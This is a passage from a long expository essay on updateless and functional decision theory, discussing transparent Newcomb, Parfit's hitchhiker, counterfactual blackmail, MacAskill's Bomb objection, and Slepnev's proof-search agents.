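| both boxes | one box | empty | $0 | $10,010 |
| both boxes | both boxes | empty | $1,000 | $11,000 |

When the predictor is perfect, the agent in the bottom row never sees the million, though it would take both boxes if it did. Its answer to "full" occurs only in the first line of the program, where the predictor works out what the agent would do, but that answer still costs the agent $999,000. No line of the program evaluates the second-row agent's answer to "empty", so the top two policies earn the same with a perfect predictor. Their earnings differ only if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, in which case it is better to take the $1,000 whenever the million is missing.

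An agent that updates on seeing the million takes both boxes, hoping for $1,001,000. With a perfect predictor, U() cannot return that amount for any agent, because A("full") would have to be "one-box" in the first line and "both boxes" in the last. As in the original problem, a causal agent would choose to commit beforehand to leaving the $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent that acts as it would have committed to act earns the same money without needing the chance to commit.

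### The hitchhiker and the blackmailer

A problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit has almost the same program. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert, and a driver who is an excellent judge of people will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him once they arrive. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (2018) puts the loss from being left in the desert at 1,000,000 and the price of the ride at 50. With a perfect driver, that gives

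```
U():
    if A("town") = pay:  place = town     else:  place = desert
    if place = desert:   return −1,000,000
    if A("town") = pay:  return −50       else:  return 0
```

A hitchhiker who has reached town and updates on that fact considers only the last line. She compares −50 with 0 and refuses to pay, so the driver would have left her in the desert. But no program A can make U() return 0, because the policy of paying gets −50 and the policy of refusing gets −1,000,000. If the driver is right with probability p about either kind of hitchhiker, paying is better when p exceeds about 0.50001, because her life is worth far more than the fare.

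Soares and Fallenstein describe a case, which they call counterfactual blackmail, where the best policy is to refuse to pay. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who has its source code, and can predict it perfectly, writes a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, then goes off unless the agent has sent him $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay.

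Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays, because paying loses it $100 million and refusing loses it $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent's policy is to refuse, he doesn't release it, and the agent loses nothing. CDT recommends building an agent that refuses for such a world, but it recommends that the agent pay once the virus is out. An updateless version of CDT refuses at both times, although it still pays in retro blackmail, a variant where the researcher predicts the agent from a copy of its original code.

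| | Transparent boxes | Hitchhiker | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | the million is there | in town | the virus is out |
| Answer of an agent that updates | both boxes | refuse | pay |
| Result of that policy | $1,000 | −1,000,000 | −$100 million |
| Answer of the best policy | one box | pay | refuse |
| Result of that policy | $1,000,000 | −50 | $0 |
| Does the best policy's agent receive the input? | yes | yes | no |

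The bottom row shows why the blackmail problem is the strangest of the three. An updateless hitchhiker reaches town and hands over the money, so we can watch her carry out her policy, but the stock-market agent never has occasion to make the refusal that protects it.

If the researcher can make mistakes, an agent that would refuse may still be blackmailed and have to refuse. Suppose that he misjudges the agent with probability e, whichever policy it has. An agent that would pay then loses $100 million with probability 1 − e, and one that would refuse loses $150 million with probability e. Refusing is better if 150e < 100(1 − e), or e < 0.4. The researcher must therefore be right more than 60% of the time for refusing to be better, a good deal more often than the predictor must be right for paying to be better in the mugging or in the desert. The case for refusing a blackmailer is weaker when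 his decision depends less on what his victim would do.

### Answers to inputs that never arrive

With a perfect predictor, it isn't obvious what a policy's answer to an impossible observation means. If a hitchhiker never pays, a driver who predicts perfectly never brings her to town, so supposing that she is there contradicts the description of the problem. By the principle of explosion, it follows both that she would pay and that she wouldn't. The Alignment Forum's entry on the *Perfect Predictor* concludes that it is unclear what exactly the driver is predicting.

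One way out is to let the driver make occasional mistakes. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* describes a case where somebody draws a number from 1 to 10,000, and the driver picks up everyone if the number is 1 and predicts perfectly otherwise. If the number is 120, we can easily imagine that it had been 1, where a hitchhiker who never pays would be standing in town. Her expected utility is −999,900, compared with −50 for one who pays. But this changes the problem, since an agent might reasonably treat a perfect predictor differently from one who errs once in ten thousand.

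One could also say the driver predicts whether it is logically coherent for the hitchhiker to be in town. It is then hard to say what the hitchhiker has decided, because she seems to have committed to refusing in an impossible situation. Since everything follows from a contradiction, that commitment is logically indistinguishable from a commitment to pay in the same situation or in another impossible one.

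The post's own proposal is to separate the situation from the input that represents it. To find out what the hitchhiker who never pays would do in town:

1. Find an agent that could be in town without contradiction, such as one that always pays.
2. Write down everything that this agent would observe there. In the post, the list begins with the rules of the problem, which the agent learns as if from an oracle, and continues with "desert at time 0" and "town at time 1".
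3. Give the same list to the program of the hitchhiker who never pays, and see what it returns.

The program's output in step 3 is, by definition, what she would do in town. Let o be the list of observations, d her decision program, and f a procedure that turns a list of observations into the number of a world description. Her act in town is then d(f(o)). The program receives only the description's number because the description itself is incoherent for an agent that never pays.

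This works because every program does something with every input, even if it only crashes. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, which has values even for inputs that nobody ever supplies. The doubling function, for example, has a definite value at some hundred-digit number that no person or machine has ever written down. So A("town") = refuse can be an ordinary true statement about a program, even though a perfect driver makes "She is in town and refuses", a statement about the world, false for every hitchhiker.

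The post's author later noticed that UDT already did something similar. *A Short Note on UDT* explains that the theory chooses a map from inputs to outputs, rather than from situations to outputs. Both maps give the same act in any situation the agent can be in. When the agent can't be in a situation, its output on that input usually explains why, as the stock-market agent's refusal explains why there is no virus. But a situation may exclude an agent for other reasons, for example if a predictor admits only agents that run particular source code, and the note concedes that UDT isn't designed for such cases. The method also gives little guidance for suppositions like "what if the thousandth digit of π were even?", where it can avoid a contradiction but doesn't show how to reason further.

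A commenter on the note objected that this turns observations into an index for looking up answers and discards the agent's understanding of where it is. The author replied that the list of observations is not arbitrary, because any agent that could be in town would take it as evidence of being there. The commenter preferred to treat the impossible situation as real enough to contain the agent, and then trace what depends on the agent's decision. On this view, decision theory can legitimately consider a hitchhiker who is in town, remembers that the driver expected her not to pay, and has not yet decided whether to pay, because her situation becomes contradictory only when someone adds her decision to the description.

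That seems correct for an agent that is still deliberating, since it doesn't yet know which of its policies is the impossible one. But it doesn't settle what the driver should do about a program that never pays, and the problem is not fully specified until his forecast covers every program he might meet. The author's definition covers them all. A third proposal was to reason about the impossible town in a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. The author answered that there are probably several ways to do this, that choosing one would need a justification, and that real agents work from inputs anyway.

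Suppose the stock-market agent has decided to refuse to pay, is certain that the researcher is perfect, and then sees that the virus is out. This can't happen according to the agent's own model of the problem. Perhaps the model is wrong and the researcher makes mistakes, in which case refusing will cost the agent $50 million more than paying. Or perhaps nothing has happened in the market, and the agent's program is running on an imaginary input inside the researcher's forecast. Soares and Fallenstein say that an agent that chooses policies acts, in a sense, as though it could not tell whether it is really observing the virus or is merely the blackmailer's prediction. It gives the answer that does best over both uses of its program, weighted by the prior, and doesn't need to believe that it is a prediction to do so.

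### What exactly the predictor predicts

Writers on transparent boxes have not all had the same predictor in mind. Some of them let her fill the box if and only if she predicts that the agent will take one box, without specifying what it sees. She might also forecast the agent's answer to "empty". If she is perfect in each case, the four policies earn the following amounts:

| Answers to "full" / "empty" | She forecasts the answer to "full" | She forecasts the answer to "empty" | She forecasts the actual choice |
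|---|---|---|---|
| one box / one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| one box / both boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| both boxes / one box | $0 | $1,001,000 | impossible |
| both boxes / both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, the best policy is to take both boxes when the million is there and one box when it isn't. This is the worst policy against a predictor who forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box. UDT applies the same rule to both predictors, but it takes one box on seeing the million only in some versions of the problem.

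One of the two odd entries in the final column, "impossible", marks the agent that would prove every forecast of its actual choice wrong. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the philosopher C. J. G. Meacham dealt with this by forbidding agents to follow such policies. That keeps the problem consistent by restricting the agent, but the fault seems to lie in the description of the predictor. MacDermott and colleagues trace it to a circle in the causal graph, where the forecast depends on the act, the act depends on the visible contents of the box, and the contents depend on the forecast. If the forecast depends on the agent's policy instead, the circle disappears, and any policy can be combined with any degree of predictive accuracy.

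The other odd entry belongs to the agent that takes one box if and only if it sees the million. The predictor will be right whether she fills the box or leaves it empty, so she can do either. Demski and Garrabrant explain that a predictor who reveals her forecast can control an agent by choosing among the forecasts that would come true, but the agent can先 choose a pattern of responses that works to its advantage. Here it can take one box whatever it sees. The predictor then has only one correct forecast, and the agent gets the million. Against this predictor, the agent should therefore leave the $1,000 behind even when it sees that the other box is empty. It should take the $1,000 if the predictor instead forecasts, with 99% accuracy, what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

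The hitchhiker could die because of the same ambiguity. Suppose her policy is to pay once she reaches town, and the driver forecasts only whether she will in fact pay him. If he expects payment, he drives her to town and she pays. If he doesn't, he leaves her in the desert and she never pays. His forecast is correct in both cases, so he could leave every hitchhiker with this policy to die without ever forecasting incorrectly. Her policy guarantees her rescue only if he forecasts her answer to the input "town", even when he drives away and she never receives it.

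## Is it rational to act on worlds known not to be actual?

An updateless agent pays the counterfactual mugger although it can see that the coin has landed the wrong way, and it refuses a blackmailer who has already made his threat. Defenders of UDT admit that such an act can cost the agent something and gain it nothing in the world it is actually in. Their main argument goes back to the time before the agent observed anything:

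1. Judged by the prior, the policy that UDT selects has the highest expected utility.
2. An agent that expected to depart from this policy would therefore pay to bind itself to it.
3. A rational agent should not need to bind itself.

They conclude that a rational agent simply carries out the policy.

### Testing the premises

The first premise assumes that the world responds only to the agent's policy, though it looks true by definition because UDT selects whichever policy scores best by the prior. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, imagines somebody who offers bad options to agents that follow FDT and great ones to agents that follow CDT. Two agents with the same policy could then earn different amounts. A reader replied that no decision theory can protect its followers from someone who punishes them for following it. That is true, but it restricts the premise to problems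 where nobody cares how the agent reasons, such as those of the mugger, the driver and the blackmailer.

Counterfactual mugging illustrates the second premise. Before the toss, an agent that expects to refuse would give up to $4,950, the difference in value between the two policies, for a device that forces it to pay. Even a causal theorist would buy the device, provided the predictor has not yet made her forecast. LessWrong's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* calls CDT and EDT *dynamically inconsistent* in this problem because they recommend one action beforehand and another when the time comes. It also gives the example of a person who keeps snoozing an alarm because rewards look different close up.

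The two cases differ in that the sleeper's values change between evening and morning, while the agent in the mugging wants money throughout and only learns how the coin landed. Changing a plan after learning something new is usually sensible. It causes trouble here only because the predictor's payment depends on what the agent would do with the information.

An agent also needs an opportunity to bind itself. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) uses the name "Son of X" for the agent that results when a follower of theory X commits itself to the policy that X recommends at that moment. Suppose the predictor forecast the agent's answer last year and the agent commits itself today. Son of CDT refuses to pay, because today's commitment can't have caused last year's forecast. Son of EDT can still have a reason to pay, because the commitment is evidence about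 the forecast. If the agent meets the predictor before committing itself, the argument from commitment gives it no reason to pay. UDT pays in all these cases, so premise 3 has to justify paying where the argument from commitment doesn't.

Premise 3 is the one that philosophers dispute. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, rejects it. In one of the paper's puzzles, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She enjoys every piece, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from Eden. A single piece never turns a finite total into an infinite one, so she does better to take each piece, whatever she does about the others. She therefore takes them all and is expelled. She could avoid this if she could bind herself to stop after a million pieces. The paper argues that when a decision rule leads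 to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves, the disaster doesn't count against the rule.

Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) shows that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it. Eve's case only partly favours UDT, though. Choosing a whole policy keeps her from taking every piece, but she has no best policy to choose, because stopping after a million and one pieces is better than stopping after a million.

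A causal theorist can also accept that an agent is better off if it never needs a binding device, and still reject the conclusion. She already grants that it would have been good to be bound, but she denies that an agent that was never bound should act as if it had been.

### Earlier versions in philosophy

Philosophers had discussed that step long before UDT. Schwarz names David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" as close forerunners of FDT. Gauthier argued that people do better if they are disposed to cooperate with those they expect to cooperate, and that an act is rational if it expresses the most advantageous disposition.

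In later work on assurances and threats, Gauthier added the condition that a person should carry out a plan only if she can expect to do better by continuing with it than she would have done had she never adopted it. The hitchhiker's plan to pay passes this test, as it does under UDT, since she loses 50 by keeping her word and would have lost 1,000,000 without having given it. Carrying out a failed threat does not pass, because it leaves the person worse off than if she had never made the threat. Unlike UDT, the test also rules out paying the counterfactual mugger, because once the coin has landed the wrong way, an agent that follows through on a plan to pay is $100 worse off than one that never had the plan.

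Edward McClennen's theory of *resolute choice* has no such test. McClennen distinguished a sophisticated chooser, who predicts which plans she would abandon and picks the best of the others, from a resolute one, who adopts the best plan and sticks to it. In the card game with Bob, a sophisticated Alice knows that she will show a Low card if she draws one, so she accepts an average loss of 50¢. A resolute Alice decides to hide her card whichever one she draws, does so, and loses 25¢.

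A resolute Alice needs no device to hold her to the plan. In *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, Ferrero (2010) describes a decision about the future as having rational authority over the agent's later conduct. She remains in control when she acts on it, rather than being controlled by a mechanism it triggered. But this authority requires that someone actually made the decision. If Alice first hears of the game when she already holds the Low card, she has no earlier plan to be resolute about, yet under UDT she should still hide the card.

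Meacham's own proposal, *cohesive decision theory*, comes closest to UDT. Under this theory, an agent should act as it would have bound itself to act given its initial probabilities, even if it never had the chance to bind itself. Meacham gives causal and evidential versions, which resemble updateless CDT and updateless EDT, but neither treats a choice as the output of an algorithm that may also run elsewhere.

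### A loss that helps nobody

Schwarz, who refereed the paper on FDT for a philosophy journal, objects to FDT's verdict on blackmail. In his example, you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you are certain never to be in such a situation again. Under FDT you should refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that could be relevant: "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." UDT also takes into account the worlds where you aren't blackmailed, so the objection applies to it too.

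How good the blackmailer is matters a great deal at these stakes. Let ruin cost you $1,000,000, and let him misjudge people of either kind with probability e. People who would pay lose 1 − e dollars on average, and people who would refuse lose 1,000,000e. Refusing is better by the prior only if e is below about one in a million. If he makes one mistake in ten million, the losses are:

| Policy | Average loss over everybody | Loss of each person he blackmails |
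|---|---|---|
| Pay | about $1 | $1 |
| Refuse | 10¢ | $1,000,000 |

Both columns are correct. Schwarz granted, in an exchange with a reader, that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average over a population. But he prefers to compare theories across a wide range of decision problems "no matter how these problems came about", which in effect means using the right-hand column. He says that he can't prove his test is better, and that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

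A reader of Schwarz's post quoted a different reply, which argues that the story doesn't establish that you are the real person being blackmailed. On this view, you might be a hypothetical version of yourself that the blackmailer is considering, and your decision determines which you are. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

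The reply is easier to defend if the blackmailer forecasts by running a detailed simulation, since you could then be inside it. *Disentangling four motivations* gives several reasons why even this defense is hard to rely on. If the predictor uses little compute to simulate a complicated agent, the simulation may behave differently from the original. A predictor could also simulate a version of the agent with different goals, such as one that wants staplers instead of paperclips, and neither version would have any reason to help the other. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor who never lies also can't tell a simulated agent that a coin has landed tails when it hasn't.

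Schwarz has another case, Procreation, where the loss is harder to dismiss as a rare accident. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against children, he would probably not exist, and he values existing, even miserably. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and he is miserable. His own disposition has no effect on whether he exists; the case depends only on his father having used the same theory. A reader objected that each father must have had a father in the same position, leading to an infinite regress. But Schwarz needs only a likely connection between one father and one son. Judged from the prior, the man does well only if never having been born counts as a loss to him. Many people who would pay the mugger will doubt that it should.

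Schwarz thinks a simpler way to build agents that blackmailers leave alone is to change what the agents want. A causal agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than give in, so it refuses and blackmailers avoid it. An agent that cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own will cooperate with the twin. In a world like ours, he would build a causal agent that cares about other people. Such an agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation practically never arises. Pride has a drawback that UDT avoids, since a proud agent also refuses a blackmailer who threatens everybody without predicting how they will respond, and then its refusal prevents no threats. How often that happens, and whether pride does better overall, are empirical questions.

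### The Bomb

The most discussed objection uses a case called Bomb, from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You face two open boxes and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and you will slowly burn to death if you take it. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to predict which box you would take. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left, and otherwise she put nothing in it. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She wrote in a note that she had predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, with a happy life ahead of you, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

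Under FDT, you should take Left. MacAskill thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he believes should constrain any decision theory. It requires you to take the act with the highest payoff when you are certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring. Here you are certain that you will burn to death if you take Left and lose only $100 if you don't.

A commenter on the critique pointed out that the story doesn't say what the simulated person saw. Let D be the amount of money that is as bad to lose as burning to death, and let ε be the predictor's error rate, 10⁻²⁴. The expected losses are then:

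| Box taken on seeing a bomb / no bomb | She forecasts your response to a bomb | She forecasts your response to no bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Left / Left | εD | εD |
| Right / Left | about $100 | ε × $100 |
| Right / Right | $100 | $100 |

The fourth policy, which takes Left only when it contains a bomb, is never the best. In the last column, UDT takes Right on seeing the bomb, as MacAskill thinks you should. UDT takes Left on seeing the bomb only if the simulated person also saw a bomb and D is less than about 10²⁶ dollars. Even if burning to death were as bad as losing a quadrillion dollars, the policy of taking Left would cost a billionth of a dollar on average.

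Demski replied in the discussion of MacAskill's critique that the choice is best according to the probabilities that define the problem. Defenders of UDT often add that losing a good bet doesn't make it a bad one. The comparison helps explain why they care about the prior, but the person in front of the bomb can still take Right, while a gambler who has lost can't take his money back.

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) answers that somebody who takes Left will almost certainly never see a bomb there. That is correct and explains the first row of the table, but MacAskill asks what to do in the one case where somebody does see one. Holding both the bomb and the predictor's accuracy fixed doesn't help either, because you would then be almost certain to take Right and would have little left to decide.

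The verdict on Bomb also depends on a very unusual prior. Suppose the prior gives probability q to worlds where somebody puts a bomb in Left regardless of what you would do, and leaves the same note. A policy of taking Left then loses about qD on average, while taking Right costs $100. If D is $10 million, Left is better only when q is below one in 100,000. A sensible person would surely think a false note more likely than that, or at least far more likely than a 10⁻²⁴ chance of error, so an updateless agent with her prior would take Right. MacAskill can stipulate a prior that excludes such worlds, and UDT then recommends Left. The case shows what UDT implies under that stipulation, but gives little reason to expect people who follow UDT to take a box they know contains a bomb.

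The commenter who noticed the ambiguity also thought that one version of the objection succeeds against UDT as a theory for humans. Suppose the simulated person saw a bomb, and you care only about what happens to you. If you are the simulation, your choice makes no difference to you, because you vanish after making it. If you are the real person, taking Left kills you. So you should take Right. UDT can't represent this preference, because its utility function ranks complete histories of the world without marking which person in them is you. Another commenter replied that, before opening her eyes, even a selfish person would bind herself to take Left. Whether it matters that she didn't actually do so is again the question about premise 3.

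MacAskill's other objections are to FDT's treatment of a choice as an algorithm's output. A predictor needn't run anything like your algorithm, since she might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. It is also unclear when two physical processes run the same algorithm. If a foreign calculator puts a minus sign in front of every positive answer, it may be computing something else, or its makers may write positive numbers that way. These objections don't affect updateless EDT, which needs only correlations between policies and predictions.

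### One question or two?

MacAskill also offers a way to reconcile UDT with CDT. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which a person follows in order to act well. In chess, for example, checkmate determines who has won, but nobody plays well by thinking only about checkmate. He proposes a global version of CDT, which evaluates acts, characters and rules alike by their expected utility. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the right act may be to defect, while the right sort of person to be may still be one who cooperates. On this view, the two theories are compatible because UDT finds the best policy and CDT finds the best act.

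An observation by Schwarz supports the separation. A policy of refusing blackmailers gets nearly all its value from worlds where no threat arrives, so there is nothing to refuse. The value UDT assigns to refusing therefore can't be an estimate of what would happen if the agent refused now.

MacAskill also objects that choosing by the prior seems to ignore what you have learned. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. Choosing by the prior seems to mean eating avocado. Demski answers that "eat whichever I turn out to prefer" is also a policy, and that it has a higher expected utility by the prior than "eat avocado".

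In defending UDT against Bomb, Demski also proposed that anyone who describes a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the construction of the problem. A world program is one such construction, and it may call the agent's decision procedure in several situations. "You see a bomb in Left" describes only one of these. If we judge the agent's answer there in isolation, we ignore how the program uses the same answer when it runs the forecast.

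The same idea can be used to check whether a problem is fair to a particular agent. The probabilities the agent is given should match what happens when agents like it go through the construction. The smoking lesion fails this check for CDT. In the story, smokers usually have the lesion, but if causal theorists all smoke, their smoking is no evidence about whether they have it, so the statistics are false for them. The transparent boxes problem passes, provided we check the agent's probabilities only against worlds that really occur.

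A stricter check would require the agent's beliefs to be accurate every time the program consults it, including inside a forecast. An agent that seems to see a million dollars would then have to allow that the box might exist only in the predictor's forecast, so even an agent that updates could have a reason to leave the $1,000 behind. The argument from constructions therefore favours UDT over updating only if the weaker check is the right one. Even then, UDT has the disadvantage that it also needs a prior from somewhere, whereas CDT and EDT can work from the agent's present beliefs.

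Another reply to MacAskill concerns what makes several decisions the decisions of one agent. The heart pumps blood that the legs need for running, and it would be odd to recommend that they work against each other. Likewise, good advice to a single agent should not set its choice in one situation against its choice in another. Global CDT seems to do that when it tells someone to be the sort of person who pays and also says that paying is the wrong act.

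Whether the choices really conflict depends on what the agent cares about. In the mugging, a policy of paying costs the agent $100 on one side of the coin and gains it $10,000 on the other. If the agent wants the highest average over both sides, paying serves that goal whichever way the coin lands. If it cares only about the actual world, and treats the toss as settling which world that is, neither policy is better on both sides, so it can refuse without undermining its own goal. This reply answers MacAskill only for agents that want the highest average, and it doesn't show that every agent should want that.

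### Keeping faith with an earlier self

Some people sympathetic to UDT now suggest recasting it as a theory of commitment and giving up the claim that burning to death in Bomb is rational. On this view, since it is often good to have made a commitment, a person should commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. If she later sees a bomb in Left, she takes that box out of loyalty to her past self, much as someone gets up early because she resolved to the night before. This requires no strange claims about changing the past. But a causal theorist can accept all of it and still call taking Left irrational. It is also unclear whether a person could keep such a commitment when her life was at stake.

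The recasting also has trouble with agents that have no past. In the discussion of *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026), the post's author asked in what sense refusing is the winning strategy for an AI blackmailed the instant it is created. A commenter answered that the AI can compare strategies using its model of the world, and refuse because refusing has the best modelled results. It needn't believe that the other outcomes exist. The post's author thought this still amounted to a metaphysical stance, since the AI acts as though its decision could make its own present situation impossible. Another commenter compared the AI's reasoning to CDT, which also considers acts that a deterministic agent will never perform. The comparison is only partly fair, because CDT considers only futures that branch from what the agent has seen, while UDT considers alternatives to what it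 has seen.

*Disentangling four motivations* sorts the possible reasons for acting as UDT recommends, starting from somebody who doesn't already accept it. Besides an earlier commitment, she might care about what happens in worlds other than her own, or suspect that she is a simulation. These reasons lead to different acts in counterfactual mugging:

| Reason for paying | Committed before the forecast | Committed after the forecast | No chance to commit |
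|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment made by a follower of CDT | pays | refuses | refuses |
| Commitment made by a follower of EDT | pays | can pay | refuses |
| EDT and concern for other possible worlds | pays | pays | pays |
| Belief that she may be in a simulation | pays | pays | pays |

The third row assumes that she either thinks there is a world where the coin landed the other way and a counterpart of hers benefits, or cares as if there were one. An orthodox causal theorist would not act on this concern, because her act has no effects in that world. The last row assumes that the predictor works by simulation and that the difficulties with that idea can be overcome.

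The remaining reason to adopt UDT is that every alternative seems worse. According to the post, this is most persuasive as a complaint about anthropic reasoning (reasoning about which of several possible observers one is). Combined with some theories that update, anthropic reasoning leads agents to accept sets of bets that are certain to lose money. But dissatisfaction with those theories doesn't determine which prior to use, and the post leaves open whether a theory that updates could be repaired.

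Part of the dispute is about the word "rational". As a commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* observed, anyone who defines rationality by the standard of CDT has made FDT worse by definition. If people said "best act" and "best policy" instead, they would agree about most of the examples before the observation. They would still give different advice to someone who made no prior commitment and is now being asked by the predictor for $100. Neither side expects paying to make her better off in her own world, but they disagree about whether the $10,000 she would have received had the coin landed the other way is a reason to pay.

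## Proving what an action leads to, and how valid proofs mislead

The dispute about paying the counterfactual mugger assumes that an agent can tell what each of its policies would lead to. Dai's algorithm gets this knowledge from an unspecified subroutine called the mathematical intuition. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev (2010) replaced this subroutine with a search for formal proofs, building on Vladimir Nesov's idea that a program can control a larger program that contains it.

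### Choosing by proof

Slepnev's agent has the source code of its own program A() and of the world program U(). Neither program takes an input or uses randomness, so the code alone determines both outputs. The agent does the following:

1. It goes through all proofs in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, up to a fixed maximum length.
2. It records every proof that ends in a sentence of the form "if A() = a then U() = u", where a is an action and u a utility.
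3. It picks the recorded sentence with the largest u and returns the action a from that sentence.

These sentences are called *consequence statements*. Early forum posts use "moral argument" for a set of them that justifies an action. If the agent has to respond to observations, *a* can stand for a whole policy, and the procedure stays the same.

Slepnev applies this to the four-line program for Newcomb's problem, where 1 means taking only the opaque box and 2 means taking both. If A() = 2, the program leaves the opaque box empty and returns 0 + 1,000, so the system can prove "if A() = 2 then U() = 1,000". If A() = 1, the program puts 1,000,000 in the opaque box and returns that amount, so the system can prove "if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000". Both proofs use only the code of U() and would be the same for any agent that returns 1 or 2. The agent compares the two utilities, returns 1, and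 gets the million.

If an agent ran U() to find out what it returns, the calculation would never end, because U() calls A(), which would run U() again. The agent can instead search through proofs up to a fixed length, and that search always finishes.

### Copies that the agent doesn't have to find

In Slepnev's program the predictor visibly calls A(). *Controlling Constant Programs*, which Nesov published later in 2010, considers a predictor with a program of her own, P(). It always returns the same value as A(), but its code may look nothing like A()'s:

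```
U2():
    box1 = 1,000
    if P() = 2:  box2 = 0               else:  box2 = 1,000,000
    if A() = 2:  return box1 + box2     else:  return box2
```

One of Slepnev's readers had suggested a simpler method than proof search, which was to replace A() in the world program with 1, then with 2, run both versions, and choose the number that gives the better result. This works for the first program, and Slepnev conceded that his method adds little there. It fails for U2() because replacing A() leaves P() unchanged, so both versions contain the same prediction and taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. To fix this, someone would have to find P() and replace it too.

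An agent that searches for proofs can use the theorem P() = A() if it has a short enough proof. A() = 2 then implies P() = 2, so the opaque box (box2) is empty and U2() returns 1,000, as before. The agent never has to decide which parts of the world count as copies of itself. Nesov goes further and recommends ignoring any slot that a problem provides for the agent's action. For example, if U2() were written as a function of the action, the agent might treat the prediction as separate from the action. He advises filling the slot with the agent's own code and then working out afresh everything that depends on it.

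Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* compares proof search with using a causal graph that has extra nodes for algorithms. To draw such a graph, someone has to identify which physical processes run the agent's algorithm, including any that run it in an unfamiliar programming language. The graph needs yet another kind of node for an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Proof search avoids this work because a proof that leads from A() = a to a value of U() has to take into account whatever copies of the agent there are. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical program, the agent can prove that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so it cooperates.

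The method fails when the agent cannot find a proof of the connection between itself and its copy. It is also only as good as the proofs the agent acts on.

### What the winning statement guarantees

According to Slepnev, the agent can reason from both A() = 1 and A() = 2 without running into contradictions, even though one of them is false, because it can't refute either during its search. If the system could refute the false one, anything would follow from it. A reader spelled out this argument for Newcomb's problem.

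Suppose that the system is sound and that the agent acts on the statement "if A() = a then U() = u". Returning a makes the first half of the statement true, so the agent receives utility u. Now suppose that its search had also produced two statements about another action b, one giving a utility of 1,000 and the other 2,000. Together they imply that A() is not b, and a few more lines would then prove "if A() = b then U() = 1,000,000,000". The agent would have returned b. Since it returned a, it found no such pair of statements, unless their proofs were so close to the maximum length that the extra lines didn't fit. In Newcomb's problem, the agent therefore finds only the two statements derived above, and it takes one box.

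The agent can't use this argument to prove that it will take one box, because the argument assumes that the proof system is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. So each action still looks possible to the agent, even though it knows its own code completely. If the agent could prove that it will take one box, it would have refuted A() = 2, and its search would find many proofs that taking both boxes leads to absurd outcomes.

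The guarantee covers the action taken and no other. A reader of Slepnev's post gave an example that shows why this matters. Let U() return 1,000 if A() = 1 and 5 otherwise, and let an adviser give the agent two statements:

- if A() = 1 then U() = 1;
- if A() = 2 then U() = 5.

The agent returns 2 and gets 5. Both of the adviser's statements are then true, the first because a material conditional is always true when its first half is false. Yet because of this advice, the agent gets 995 less than it could have. The reader's adviser stated probabilities, which this example doesn't need, though the same fault also affects agents that reason with them.

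The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. The statement "if A() = 1 then U() = 0" is false of an agent that takes one box. If an agent takes both boxes because it has accepted this statement, A() = 1 is false, so the statement is true. Because the agent made no logical error, nothing that happens afterwards can show it that taking both boxes was a mistake.

Slepnev warned that his method would fail badly if one agent used it to reason about another. Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which the actions High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and the agent is a program that always returns Low. A proof searcher looks for the best action for this program, first checking whether it can prove that Med yields 3. Peano arithmetic easily proves that the program does not return Med, so by the principle of explosion it also proves "if A() = Med then U() = 3". The searcher therefore recommends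 Med. When the searcher and the agent are the same program, this short proof is not available, because what the agent returns depends on what the search finds.

The agent's dependence on its own search can also be a weakness. An adviser can mislead with a true statement even if it has no proof, but an agent that demands proofs can be misled only by a provable statement. The five-and-ten problem uses this dependence to construct a proof of a misleading statement.

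### Löb's theorem

Logicians write □S for the sentence of arithmetic that expresses "S has a proof". Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is about sentences of the form □S → S, or "if S has a proof, then S":

If the system proves □S → S, then it proves S.

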